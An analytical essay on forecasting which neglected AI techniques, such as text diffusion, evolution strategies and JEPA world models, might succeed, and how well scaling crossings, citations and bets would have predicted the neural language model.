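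Their scaling laws suggest that more compute alone won't close the gap soon. The exponent is 0.0659 for full diffusion and 0.0618 for the autoregressive model, so diffusion does gain slightly more from extra compute. With their coefficients, the two curves cross at

C* = (57.87 / 40.95)^(1/0.0041) ≈ 4 × 10^36 FLOP

The crossing would come at roughly ten billion times the compute of the largest current training runs, based on Mohri and colleagues' figure for those runs. If the true difference between the exponents were twice as large and the results at 10^20 FLOP stayed the same, the crossing would come at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or some 40 times the largest runs. An error of that size is possible because Wang and colleagues used the same step size for every model and regard the exponents as valid only within the range they tested.

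A shortage of text could lead diffusion models to overtake autoregressive ones much sooner. Wang and colleagues cite two studies, by Prabhudesai and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues, in which models were trained many times on the same limited text and the diffusion models eventually overtook the autoregressive ones. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the model can keep learning from the same text. The missing complement could therefore be a combination of plentiful compute and little fresh text. However, laboratories can put off that shortage by having models write new training text, and they could also find ways to make autoregressive models benefit more from repeated text.

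### Evolution strategies in place of gradients

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, needs a backward pass. An evolution strategy only needs to run the network forwards. It makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise ε_i to the weights θ of each copy, and gives each copy a score R_i. It then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + α × (1 / Nσ) × Σ R_i ε_i

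Here σ is the size of the noise and α is the step size. For example, suppose a network has a single weight θ, currently 0, and its score is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. With σ = 1, a copy with noise +1 scores −4, and a copy with noise −1 scores −16. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives −4 + 16 = 12. Dividing by the two copies gives 6, which is exactly the slope that calculus gives. With billions of weights, a few random tries give a much noisier estimate.

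Ingo Rechenberg developed evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used the method, with up to 1,440 parallel workers, to train networks for games and simulated robots. It can train networks that have no gradient, such as those that use only integers, and the computers need to exchange little more than scores.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made evolution strategies about a hundred times faster for networks with billions of weights. Adding noise to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights normally takes 16.8 million random numbers for each copy of the network. Their method, EGGROLL, needs only 8,192 because it builds the noise by multiplying a column of 4,096 numbers by a row of 4,096. With over a million copies, they trained a small whole-number language model from scratch to an error of 3.40 bits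 per byte. A Transformer with the same number of layers reached 3.58, but it was trained by backpropagation with plain gradient descent, which is a weak baseline, and EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) explains why zero-order pretraining is harder for larger models. The noise in the gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of weights, M, so a larger model needs proportionally more tries. Each try also takes more compute, so the compute for one step grows as M², compared with M for backpropagation. Scaling the paper's model from 8.44 million weights to the size of GPT-3 would therefore increase the disadvantage about 21,000-fold. The researchers reduced the problem by training two smaller networks separately on different kinds of text, so that noise in one cannot affect the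 other's score, but the networks cannot learn anything jointly.

Another way around the problem is to add noise to fewer values. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal et al., 2026) adds noise to the outputs instead. It does this separately for every token, so one run through the network tests thousands of random changes. *Dust* estimates that this is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL on a Transformer. At most population sizes, a model with 243 million weights also did better than one 120 times smaller, though many researchers would have expected it to do worse.

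According to the Chinese trade report *抛弃反向传播也能预训练大模型，Q Labs 发布 Dust 零阶优化算法* (杨, 2026), Dahal and colleagues work at Q Labs, a small laboratory in which Jeff Dean of Google has invested, and the lab's Dust algorithm still needs more compute than backpropagation. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public contest for training language models without a backward pass, shows that Dust matches backpropagation when both use plain gradient descent but falls behind when both use AdamW. Ten days into the contest, Q Labs reported a 4,000-fold speed-up. The method is therefore improving fast, though so large a gain also means that it started out very inefficient.

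Evolution strategies are much closer to practical use for fine-tuning a model that has already learned language. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on arithmetic puzzles. With the same hardware and time, a recurrent model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. The two methods performed about equally well on Transformers.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes 2025 work that fine-tuned language models using only 30 randomly changed copies. Researchers had long assumed that this would take thousands. A plausible reason it worked is that many different changes can improve a trained model, so a random one has a fair chance of helping. Risto Miikkulainen, one of the researchers behind the result, has worked on evolving neural networks for decades.

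*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies lose older abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replies that this finding rests on one model, one training task and one other benchmark, so the model may have overfit a small training set. More varied experiments could settle this within months, because fine-tuning takes little compute.

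### Local learning rules

A local learning rule changes each weight using only nearby information, such as the activity of the two units it connects. Donald Hebb proposed the best-known one in 1949, as a theory of the brain. Backpropagation, by contrast, has to store every layer's output and then send an error signal back through the layers in order. Local rules could save memory and let all layers learn at the same time. They could also train devices whose exact behaviour nobody can write down as an equation.

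Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, proposed a local method called Forward-Forward in 2022. The network receives real examples and false ones, such as a picture of a 7 with the label 4. Each layer learns to be very active for real examples and less active for false ones, without using any signal from the layers above. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, its error rate was about 41%, compared with 37% to 39% for backpropagation on a similar network.

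Two results from 2025 are better. Li, Teh and Pascanu divided a network into blocks that learn separately to recover the correct label from a noisy version of it. Their method, NoProp, classified about 80% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, as did the same network trained with backpropagation. But each block still uses ordinary gradients internally, so the method is only partly local. The best image networks had also passed 99% on this test years earlier. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley used predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next, to train networks with up to 128 layers. This was far more than anyone had managed with predictive coding before, though only on simple tasks such as recognizing digits and items of clothing.

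Results on small tasks have been misleading before. In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton, tested several biologically inspired learning methods on ImageNet, the large photograph collection that AlexNet was trained on, and found that they did far worse than backpropagation. Dust is probably the most impressive recent result, though it counts as "local" only under a loose definition, because its updates combine noise within a layer with scores sent from the end of the network. It is also the only one of these methods with evidence from language models of any size.

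Hinton suggested that local rules would suit cheap analogue computers, in which no two chips behave identically. The impact of local rules would then depend on analogue computing, which is itself still waiting for its impact. Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman backed, worked on a local rule for analogue circuits, but by 2025 it was looking for a buyer after failing to raise more money. Hinton has since become more doubtful, saying in 2023 that backpropagation on digital computers might be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses.

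### Spiking networks and analogue chips

A spiking network copies another feature of the brain. An ordinary unit outputs a number at every step, while a spiking unit adds up its inputs over time, sends a brief pulse only when the total reaches a threshold, and then starts again. If most units are silent most of the time, a suitable chip can save energy by skipping their computations. Carver Mead was designing brain-like chips by the late 1980s, and Wolfgang Maass analysed the computing power of spiking networks in 1997.

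An analogue chip saves energy by storing weights as physical quantities and doing the arithmetic in the same place. By Ohm's law, a voltage of 2 across a conductance of 3 produces a current of 6. If several such currents flow into one wire, they add up by themselves:

current = Σ voltage_i × conductance_i

This is the weighted sum that a neural network needs most often, and the chip gets it without moving any weights from memory.

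The results from 2025 are promising but indirect. SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The smaller one began answering a four-million-token prompt over 100 times as fast as a comparable Transformer. But the speedup came largely from linear attention, and the model ran on ordinary graphics chips, which cannot make much use of silent units. Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, Intel's brain-inspired chip. The model produced text up to three times as fast as a Transformer on a small Nvidia chip, using half the energy.

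Leroux and colleagues designed an analogue circuit that computes attention in memory. From simulations, they estimated that it could use up to 10,000 times less energy for this step than a graphics chip, but attention is only part of a language model's work. Analogue arithmetic is also imprecise, so Büchel and colleagues at IBM retrained models with up to 3.8 billion weights to tolerate realistic chip noise. The models then did about as well as digital ones with weights rounded to 4 bits.

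Naveen Rao, who had sold AI companies to Intel and Databricks, founded Unconventional AI to build computers that use the physics of their circuits in this way. The company raised $475 million in December 2025. The record of earlier companies is a reason for caution. Mythic, which makes analogue chips, ran out of money in 2022 before new investors rescued it.

Sceptics point out that the numbers have to be converted back to digital between layers, and that the converters can use up much of the energy saved. A new chip also has to compete with graphics chips that improve every year and with the software already written for them. This is another example of the hardware lottery. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, worries that specialized AI chips may be narrowing the range of workable algorithms too early. The missing complement is a chip that holds a useful language model and uses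 much less energy per token, converters included, at the same accuracy. Finding out whether such a chip is possible could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Learning that continues after deployment

Companies usually train a language model, freeze its weights and release it. Many assistants now store information about their users by saving notes and putting them back into the prompt. The model processes these notes like any other text, and its weights stay the same.

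The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. A network stores many facts in the same weights. Training on a new fact adjusts those weights to fit it, and nothing in the procedure protects the old facts. Ordinary training avoids this by mixing all the material together, but a model in use receives new material one piece at a time.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley tested a way to reduce how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. Their model has a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. When it learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that the model reads much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Afterwards, its score on an older set of questions had fallen by 11%. The drop was 89% when training could change every weight, and 71% with a popular method that adds a small set of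 new weights.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes about a passage and train on them. Once the model had learned to write useful notes, it answered 47% of questions about such passages correctly from memory, up from 33%. But as it studied more passages, it answered fewer questions about the earlier ones correctly.

Continued learning already works commercially in a narrow form. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit several times a day, based on which suggestions people accept. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often. All its users share one model, which learns a single skill from an immediate and clear signal. An assistant that learned each user's job would have much less feedback to learn from.

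Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has argued for years that AI systems should learn continually. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that ordinary networks can lose the ability to learn. On a long series of image tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, co-founded Adaption Labs in 2025 to build models that adapt after release.

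Sceptics of continual learning think that better notes and longer prompts will make it unnecessary, for most purposes, to keep updating a model's weights after release. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete than changes to the weights. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. A company that tests a model before release would have to keep testing one that continued to learn afterwards. So even if models could learn new things without forgetting old ones, that might not be enough without a quick and reliable way to check each new version.

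### World models that predict representations

A world model predicts what will happen next, often given a possible action. Some world models generate video, pixel by pixel. Yann LeCun considers this wasteful, because nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move and a robot rarely needs to know. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed that AI systems plan with a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts only a summary of the future.

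An encoder E turns the current scene x and the later scene y into lists of numbers, called representations. A predictor P then tries to get from the first list to the second, given an action a, and training reduces the error:

error = |P(E(x), a) − E(y)|²

The encoder can bring the error to zero by giving every scene the same representation, but then the network has learned nothing. Designers prevent this in various ways, such as by penalizing representations that are not spread out enough.

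The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025. It learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of this data. Given a picture of the goal, the program used the predictor to test many possible movements and chose the one predicted to end closest to the goal. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65%. Planning each movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video.

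LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and started AMI Labs to pursue this programme. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. In July 2026 he was still describing large language models as a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He also took up neural networks when they were unfashionable, in the 1980s. An interview quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) describes them at that time as "practically a dead field", though one reader there calls this an exaggeration.

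LeCun's record as a forecaster of language models is worse. In early 2022 he argued that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer such questions. V-JEPA 2 shows that the approach works but not that it is necessary, because robots with other kinds of software can also pick up a cup. According to Tech Times, work that LeCun's circle published in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models are still brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that a vice-president of AMI Labs described the company in September as being in a "research and building phase".

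It is hard to say whether the technique lacks enough recordings of robots, enough compute, or a way to plan in stages, from "make coffee" down to each movement of a hand. LeCun emphasizes planning in stages, but he has not said how well a system must do it to be more useful than a language model. If AMI Labs has no success by 2030, its supporters could say that any one of these was still missing.

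### Capsule networks as a control

A list of promising techniques should include one that did not succeed, to check whether a forecaster could have told the difference. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced the capsule network in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* in 2017, the same year as the Transformer. An ordinary unit in an image network outputs one number, while a capsule outputs several, which together represent how likely an object is to be present and its position, size and tilt. A capsule that detects a nose and one that detects a mouth each predict where the whole face should be. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens the connections from both to the capsule for faces. It repeats this step, called routing, several times for each image.

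The capsule network got 0.25% of MNIST digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for an ordinary convolutional network. It also got 79% right on digits stretched or rotated in ways it had not seen in training, compared with 66% for the convolutional network. Hinton was the most famous researcher in the field and had been pursuing the idea for years. Sabour and colleagues compared capsule research to research on recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century. In their view, recurrent networks had needed many small insights before they could beat a mature technology. They were therefore predicting technical dormancy much like what neural language models had just come through.

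Nearly a decade later, capsule networks have not spread beyond research and a few specialized uses. There were some warning signs in 2017. On CIFAR-10, a combination of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, compared with about 3% for the best ordinary networks. The Transformer, by contrast, had beaten the best systems on a full-size translation task with less training, and it ran well on the chips people already had.

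A rule that accepts only techniques with a win on a full-size task would reject most dormant ones. Diffusion models had only modest results on small images in 2015, and five years later they were producing good photographs. It is more useful to ask why a technique did poorly. Sabour and colleagues explained that capsules try to account for everything in an image, so they do badly with varied backgrounds. More data would not remove that problem, because realistic photographs contain more clutter than handwritten digits do. The neural language model's main problem was that training took too long, and faster chips were bound to help with that.

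Later tests supported the pessimistic view. In 2019 Paik, Kwak and Kim found that the routing step often worked no better than giving every connection the same strength. In 2023 Mitterreiter and colleagues reported that more capsules became inactive as networks got deeper. Hooker's explanation, that capsules ran badly on the available chips, may still be partly right, since slow experiments discourage people from fixing a method's faults. But faster chips would not have made the inactive capsules active again.

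Of the six candidates, local learning rules look most like capsules did in 2017, because they have a famous supporter and good results mainly on small images. Text diffusion looks least like capsules did, because companies have already run it at full size and measured its cost.

### Ranking the candidates

The table ranks the six techniques by how precisely anyone can state the missing complement and how easily they could test whether it would be enough. A high rank means a technique's prospects are easier to judge in advance, not that it is likely to succeed. World models have attracted far more money than local learning rules but rank last because their supporters have not agreed on what is missing.

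| Rank | Technique | Missing complement | How specific it is | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text diffusion | A shortage of fresh text relative to compute | High: researchers have measured the compute gap and seen it reverse on repeated text | Train both kinds of model on the same fixed text with more and more compute |
| 2 | Evolution strategies | For training from scratch, far more compute or a much less noisy estimate | High: the extra cost over backpropagation is a single number | Compare the compute needed to reach the same error, with AdamW on both sides, as models grow |
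| 3 | Learning after deployment | A way to add knowledge without losing old knowledge, and quick checks on each new version | Medium: forgetting is easy to measure, but the checks are not well defined | Teach a model thousands of facts one after another and retest its old abilities |
| 4 | Spiking networks and analogue chips | A chip that holds a useful model and saves energy overall | Medium to high, but somebody has to build the chip first | Measure energy per token for a whole model at equal accuracy |
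| 5 | Local learning rules | Analogue hardware that needs them, or a rule that works on large tasks | Low to medium: the first depends on another unproven technique | Train a language model and compare it with backpropagation at several sizes |
| 6 | World models that predict representations | Robot data, compute, planning in stages, or some combination | Low: no agreed amount or threshold | Compare with video and language models on long tasks in unfamiliar places |

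## How could a forecaster spot such a technique in advance?

A forecaster could compare how fast techniques improve with scale, project when the complements they still lack will arrive, watch who cites a neglected paper, or ask people to bet. In hindsight, it is easy to make any of these methods "predict" the success of the neural language model. A fairer test is to use only what people knew in 2003 or 2010 and count the false alarms, the techniques that looked just as promising but had little impact.

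### Turning a crossing into a date

Suppose the scaling laws of an old and a new method cross at C* FLOP. If the largest training runs use C0 today and grow by a factor g each year, they will reach the crossing after

years = ln(C* / C0) / ln(g)

Because of the logarithms, a large error in C* causes a fairly small error in the date. In the worked example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.07, misjudging the gap between them by 5% could change C* elevenfold. At the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, 4.1-fold a year, an elevenfold error shifts the date by 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for the largest language models at fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The shift is then 1.5 years, with a range of 1.3 to 1.7 years across that interval.

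Errors in real cases can be much larger. The table below gives dates for two crossings discussed earlier, one between text diffusion and autoregressive models and the other between unfiltered and filtered web text. The count starts from xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Its training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest that Epoch AI knows of.

| Crossing | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's compute | Date at 5-fold growth a year | Date at 2.5-fold growth a year |
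|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion overtakes, with the fitted exponents | 4 × 10^36 | 8 billion | 2039 | 2050 |
| Diffusion overtakes, if the exponents differ by twice as much | 2 × 10^28 | 40 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Unfiltered text overtakes | 10^30 | 2,000 | 2030 | 2033 |

So the same diffusion experiments are consistent with a crossing next year or in the middle of the century. If the exponents differ by only half as much as the fit suggests, the crossing moves to about 10^53 FLOP, which is too much compute for a date estimate to be useful.

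The last column uses the growth rate of the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Growth in training compute could slow towards that rate. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can't keep doing once they hold a large share of it. The length of training runs has also been growing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, and anything longer is probably a poor use of money. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues note that a slowdown would delay the discovery of such methods as well as their use, because nobody could run the tests that reveal them.

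In 2003, comparing slopes would have misled a forecaster. The neural network's lead over the best n-gram model was smaller on the larger text, so a forecaster would have expected the lead to disappear. The same approach would have favoured sentence mixture models, which sort sentences into types, such as financial news, and keep separate n-gram statistics for each type. Goodman found that they lowered perplexity by about 7% with 100,000 words of training text and by nearly 19% with 284 million. Goodman thought this was a good sign for the technique, since training texts would keep growing. Training texts did grow, but sentence mixture models fell out of use along with the n-gram.

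In 2010, the advantage of Mikolov and colleagues' neural language model grew from 19% to 29% with more text, though they had also enlarged the network. A forecaster who looked for advantages that grew with more text would therefore have missed the neural language model in 2003 and found it in 2010, about six years before Google Translate switched to neural networks.

Good results in small models can still be false alarms. In *The End of Transformers?*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed designs that avoid the Transformer's computationally heavy attention. Among models with around a billion weights, Samba and RWKV-7 beat well-known Transformers on several benchmarks. Between 14 and 70 billion weights, the only alternatives left in the comparison were hybrids that mix attention with another mechanism, and only one of them was realistically competitive. None of the ten highest-ranked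 chatbots in July 2025 was known to use an alternative design. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate how each design improves with size. But a forecaster who had used the billion-weight results to pick future leaders would have been wrong about at least Samba and RWKV-7.

### Projecting when the complements arrive

The historian Thomas Hughes used the military term "reverse salient" for a part of a technological system that lags behind the rest and holds it back, an idea Gwern Branwen discusses in *Timing Technology*. Edison looked for such parts in his electrical system and worked on them. A forecaster can similarly list everything a technique lacks, find the trend in each item's price or performance, and project when the last one will be good enough.

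In 2003, Bengio and colleagues more or less listed what their neural language model still needed: faster training, hundreds of millions of words of text, and recurrent networks. Enough text was available that year, when the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes data to language researchers, released English Gigaword, with about 1.8 billion words of news.

Computing power had a well-known trend. The news model took three weeks on 40 processors to make five passes through 14 million words. Suppose the goal was to do the same with 500 million words in one week:

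(500 / 14) × 3 ≈ 107 times as fast, or 6.7 doublings

In 2003, people usually expected computers to double in power every 18 months to two years. At that pace, computers would reach the goal between 2013 and 2016. Google Translate switched to a neural network in 2016.

This looks like a very good forecast, but it depends on a goal chosen by someone who knows the answer. With a network ten times as large, the date moves to between 2018 and 2023. In 2003, Bengio and Senécal published a way to speed up training by sampling words. If such a shortcut had cut the work tenfold, the date would have been 2008 or 2009. All of these goals would have been reasonable.

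The method does much worse for ChatGPT. Even if someone in 2003 had known that it would take as much compute as GPT-3, that meant a 75-million-fold increase, or 26 doublings. A laboratory with the same budget would have reached that level between 2042 and 2055. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because companies became willing to spend far more than any research group of 2003, which can't be predicted from price trends for chips.

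Most items on the list had no trend to project at all.

| Complement | State in 2003 | Projected arrival | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough text | 1.8 billion words of news | Already there | By 2005, Schwenk and Gauvain had more text than they could train on |
| Computing power | Three weeks on 40 processors | 2013–2016, for the goal above | Google Translate switched in 2016 |
| A cheaper output layer | Early sampling shortcut | None possible | Mnih and Teh's method, 2012 |
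| Memory for distant words | LSTM, published in 1997 | None possible | LSTM language models in 2012, Transformer in 2017 |
| A way to train many layers | Researchers knew the difficulty | None possible | Adam and residual connections, mid-2010s |
| Human answers to learn from | Not on Bengio and colleagues' list | None possible | Instruction tuning of GPT-3, 2022 |

Such a projection is therefore best read as the earliest date a technique could reach a given goal on a given budget. Missing ideas can delay the technique, and a larger budget or an unexpected shortcut can bring it forward. Gwern's example of a lucky shortcut is Guglielmo Marconi, who tried to send radio signals across the Atlantic when there was good reason to think it impossible. He succeeded because a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects radio waves, which nobody knew at the time.

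Experts can also overlook the most important obstacle. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie wrote that most AI researchers polled the year before had expected human-level AI to take between 10 and 100 years. He reported "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations". Gwern estimates that the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million.

### How many other techniques were waiting for faster computers?

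In 2003, many techniques had good results and needed more computing power or data. The table below covers four from language modelling alone.

| Technique | Result by 2003 | What it seemed to need | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Beat the best n-gram model by 19% on a small text | Faster computers | Basis of today's language models |
| Maximum entropy model, which combines many kinds of evidence about the next word | 32% to 39% lower perplexity than a trigram (Rosenfeld, 1996) | Faster computers | Neural networks replaced it |
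| Parser-based model, which works out each sentence's grammar | Beat a trigram (Charniak, 2001) | Faster parsing and more text with its grammar marked by hand | Neural networks replaced it |
| Sentence mixture model | Advantage grew with more text | More text | Disappeared with n-grams |

That makes three false alarms for one success. The real ratio was probably worse, because failed techniques are easier to forget and this list includes only the ones that are still easy to find.

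The most instructive false alarm is genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by changing them at random, combining them and keeping the ones that work best. In *Genetic Programming IV* (2003), John Koza and colleagues reported that their results had become more substantial with each of five roughly tenfold increases in computing time. The technique worked, computing power was an obvious complement and the trend was reliable, so a forecaster had strong reason to expect a large impact. Computers have since become thousands of times more powerful, but genetic programming has not become a standard way to write software.

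In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which also breeds programs but has a language model write the changes. It found a faster version of one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's language model. Perhaps genetic programming was missing a complement that nobody could have named in 2003, a program that makes sensible changes instead of random ones, and was not a false alarm. The ratio of three to one depends on how long the person scoring old forecasts waits before calling a technique a failure.

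By 2010 computers were closer to having the power needed, but the right technique was no easier to pick out. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld computer company Palm, was promoting hierarchical temporal memory, a learning method modelled on the brain's cortex. It too looked as if it might benefit from more computing power, but it has had little practical use since. Many deep learning researchers thought that deep networks first had to learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. AlexNet skipped that step and won the ImageNet competition two years later. Those researchers had chosen the right technique but were wrong about one of the things it needed.

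### Can citations reveal a sleeping beauty before it wakes?

A forecaster can watch a technique's citations without understanding the technique, but most published methods recognize sleeping beauties, papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited, only after they have attracted attention. In *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, Hu, Chen and Cui (2023) looked for them among AI papers from 1990 to 2010 by comparing each paper's citations over time with those of a known sleeping beauty, Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, which took more than 60 years to attract much attention.

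Dynamic time warping can stretch either curve in time before measuring the distance between them. The yearly counts 0, 0, 1, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 have a distance of zero, because stretching the first curve's quiet period makes them match. The method can therefore detect the same pattern in a paper that was rarely cited for five years and one that was rarely cited for fifty.

Hu and colleagues started with 524,599 papers but examined only the 1% with the most citations up to 2019, which excludes every paper that never awoke. They then labelled the closest 1% of the remaining 5,245 papers as sleeping beauties, which gave 52, or 262 with a 5% cut-off. Those totals follow from the cut-offs, so they don't show how common sleeping beauties are in AI. They also don't report an error rate for forecasts. To measure one, Hu and colleagues would have to hide all citations after, say, 2003, choose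 the papers most likely to awaken, and see how many did.

A preliminary test only narrowly separated sleeping beauties written by Nobel laureates from ordinary highly cited papers, even with hindsight. The least typical sleeping beauty was 0.562 from the benchmark, while five ordinary papers averaged 0.601.

Patents are a better source of early warnings, since they often cite a sleeping paper before scientists do. But the figure a forecaster needs is how often a patent citation leads to nothing. Let p be the share of neglected papers that eventually awaken, s the share of those that show the signal beforehand, and f the share of the others that show it too. Then

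false alarms per success = (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

Van Raan found that one neglected physics paper in 19,000 awakened, and the earlier study of papers cited by patents suggests that patents cite at most about 70% of the papers that awaken. Even if patents cite only 1% of the papers that never awaken, a forecaster relying on patent citations would get about 270 false alarms for every success. With the medical estimate of one awakening in a thousand, there would be about 14. The 1% is a guess, but it would have to be much lower for patent citations to be a reliable signal on their own.

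Citations from another field can also be a sign, because people working on a different problem often rediscover an old paper. Ke and colleagues found many sleeping beauties whose late citations came from other disciplines. But papers on general methods attract such citations all the time, so this signal also produces false alarms.

None of this would have helped with the neural language model, which was never neglected.

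### Bets, markets and surveys

In 1995, Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Labs, who had helped invent the support vector machine, bet a dinner that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. His colleague Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a quantitative explanation of why large neural networks work on large datasets. Both lost. Yann LeCun, who witnessed the bets, had built networks of the 1995 kind that were still reading cheques in 2005. But an observer in 2003 would have learned little from the bets about whether neural networks would ever matter much beyond such uses.

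General opinion would have misled a forecaster. The newsletter essay *Technology changes fast* describes a humorous article from December 2006 in which an expert on neural networks had no career options except being a professor. AlexNet appeared less than six years later. The essay concludes that nobody in 2006 could have known which approach to AI would succeed, or whether any would. This goes slightly too far, because specialists had named slow computers as the obstacle to neural networks since the 1980s, although people said the same about genetic programming.

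A current bet is closer to what a forecaster would want. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that the Transformer would still dominate language processing on 1 January 2027. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on most language benchmarks.

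Rush was interested in S4, a state-space model and a forerunner of Mamba. While preparing a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years, he had also concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. Yet in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he said he would probably lose his bet against the Transformer. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes to its design. Chip designers might then build the Transformer into their hardware, making alternatives even less attractive. Rush called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing, and said he took his side because he was optimistic that a small lab could still come up with something radically new.

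With less than four weeks to go, Frankle is very likely to win. The main doubt is over the word "Transformer-like". Rush told a Manifold trader that a mixture-of-experts model still counts if the experts are Transformers, but in 2022 he wasn't sure whether a diffusion model made of Transformer layers would count. Hybrids are harder to classify. According to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, one recent model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 16 layers of attention and 48 of linear attention with the delta rule. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, note that such hybrids can outperform pure Transformers. If a model with three-quarters of its attention layers replaced is still Transformer-like, Rush could be largely right about the technology and still lose.

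The markets on this question disagree. Manifold has shown a 64% chance that Frankle wins, with 129 traders. Metaculus, which has had almost the same question open since May 2024, has shown 72% with 13 forecasters, then 90% with 16 and 98% with 19. The wording doesn't explain Manifold's lower figure, since its "Transformer-like" is easier to satisfy than Metaculus's "transformer". The forecasts may date from different times, but a few people can also easily distort markets this small.

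Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* is smaller still, with only three traders, and has shown a 46% chance. Its rules would count a diffusion language model as a new architecture, so such a model could make this market resolve yes while Frankle still wins his bet.

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman as saying that he would bet on finding another architecture as big an improvement as the Transformer was over the LSTM. He gave no date or definition, so his prediction can't be tested. Frankle and Rush's bet is more specific, but it covers only whether something will replace the Transformer, not what. A prediction market for dormant techniques would need a separate question for each candidate, and almost nobody would trade most of them. No such market existed in 2003 that could have produced false alarms or identified the neural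 language model.

### Knowing what will happen but not when

Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often foresee which technologies will arrive but can rarely say when. His main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers described much of the digital life of the following decades, including pocket computers and fast networks. Very few of the people in the book got rich from these ideas, because they tried them too early or too late and others with better timing succeeded.

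Virtual reality illustrates how an idea can wait for its parts to become cheap. People imagined it in the 1950s, and companies spent heavily on headsets in the 1980s and 1990s. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of the field, says those headsets failed because parts such as sensors, screens and batteries cost too much. Smartphones later made these parts cheap, much as video game sales funded the chips that neural networks needed. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, believes someone could have built his product for about $500 in 2008, several years before he did, but nobody was checking whether the parts had become cheap enough.

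Luckey also explains why asking researchers doesn't help. Many of them knew that the headsets of the time were too heavy, slow and expensive, but no one wants to publish a paper concluding that their field should shut down for 20 years.

The evidence for the "what" half of the argument is weaker than for the "when" half. Gwern chose a laboratory whose predictions turned out well. He mentions the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government programme for AI computers in the 1980s, but doesn't count how many confident predictions failed in the same way. Virtual reality headsets are also still far less common than phones. The false alarms among language models suggest that people in 2003 had trouble predicting "what" too.

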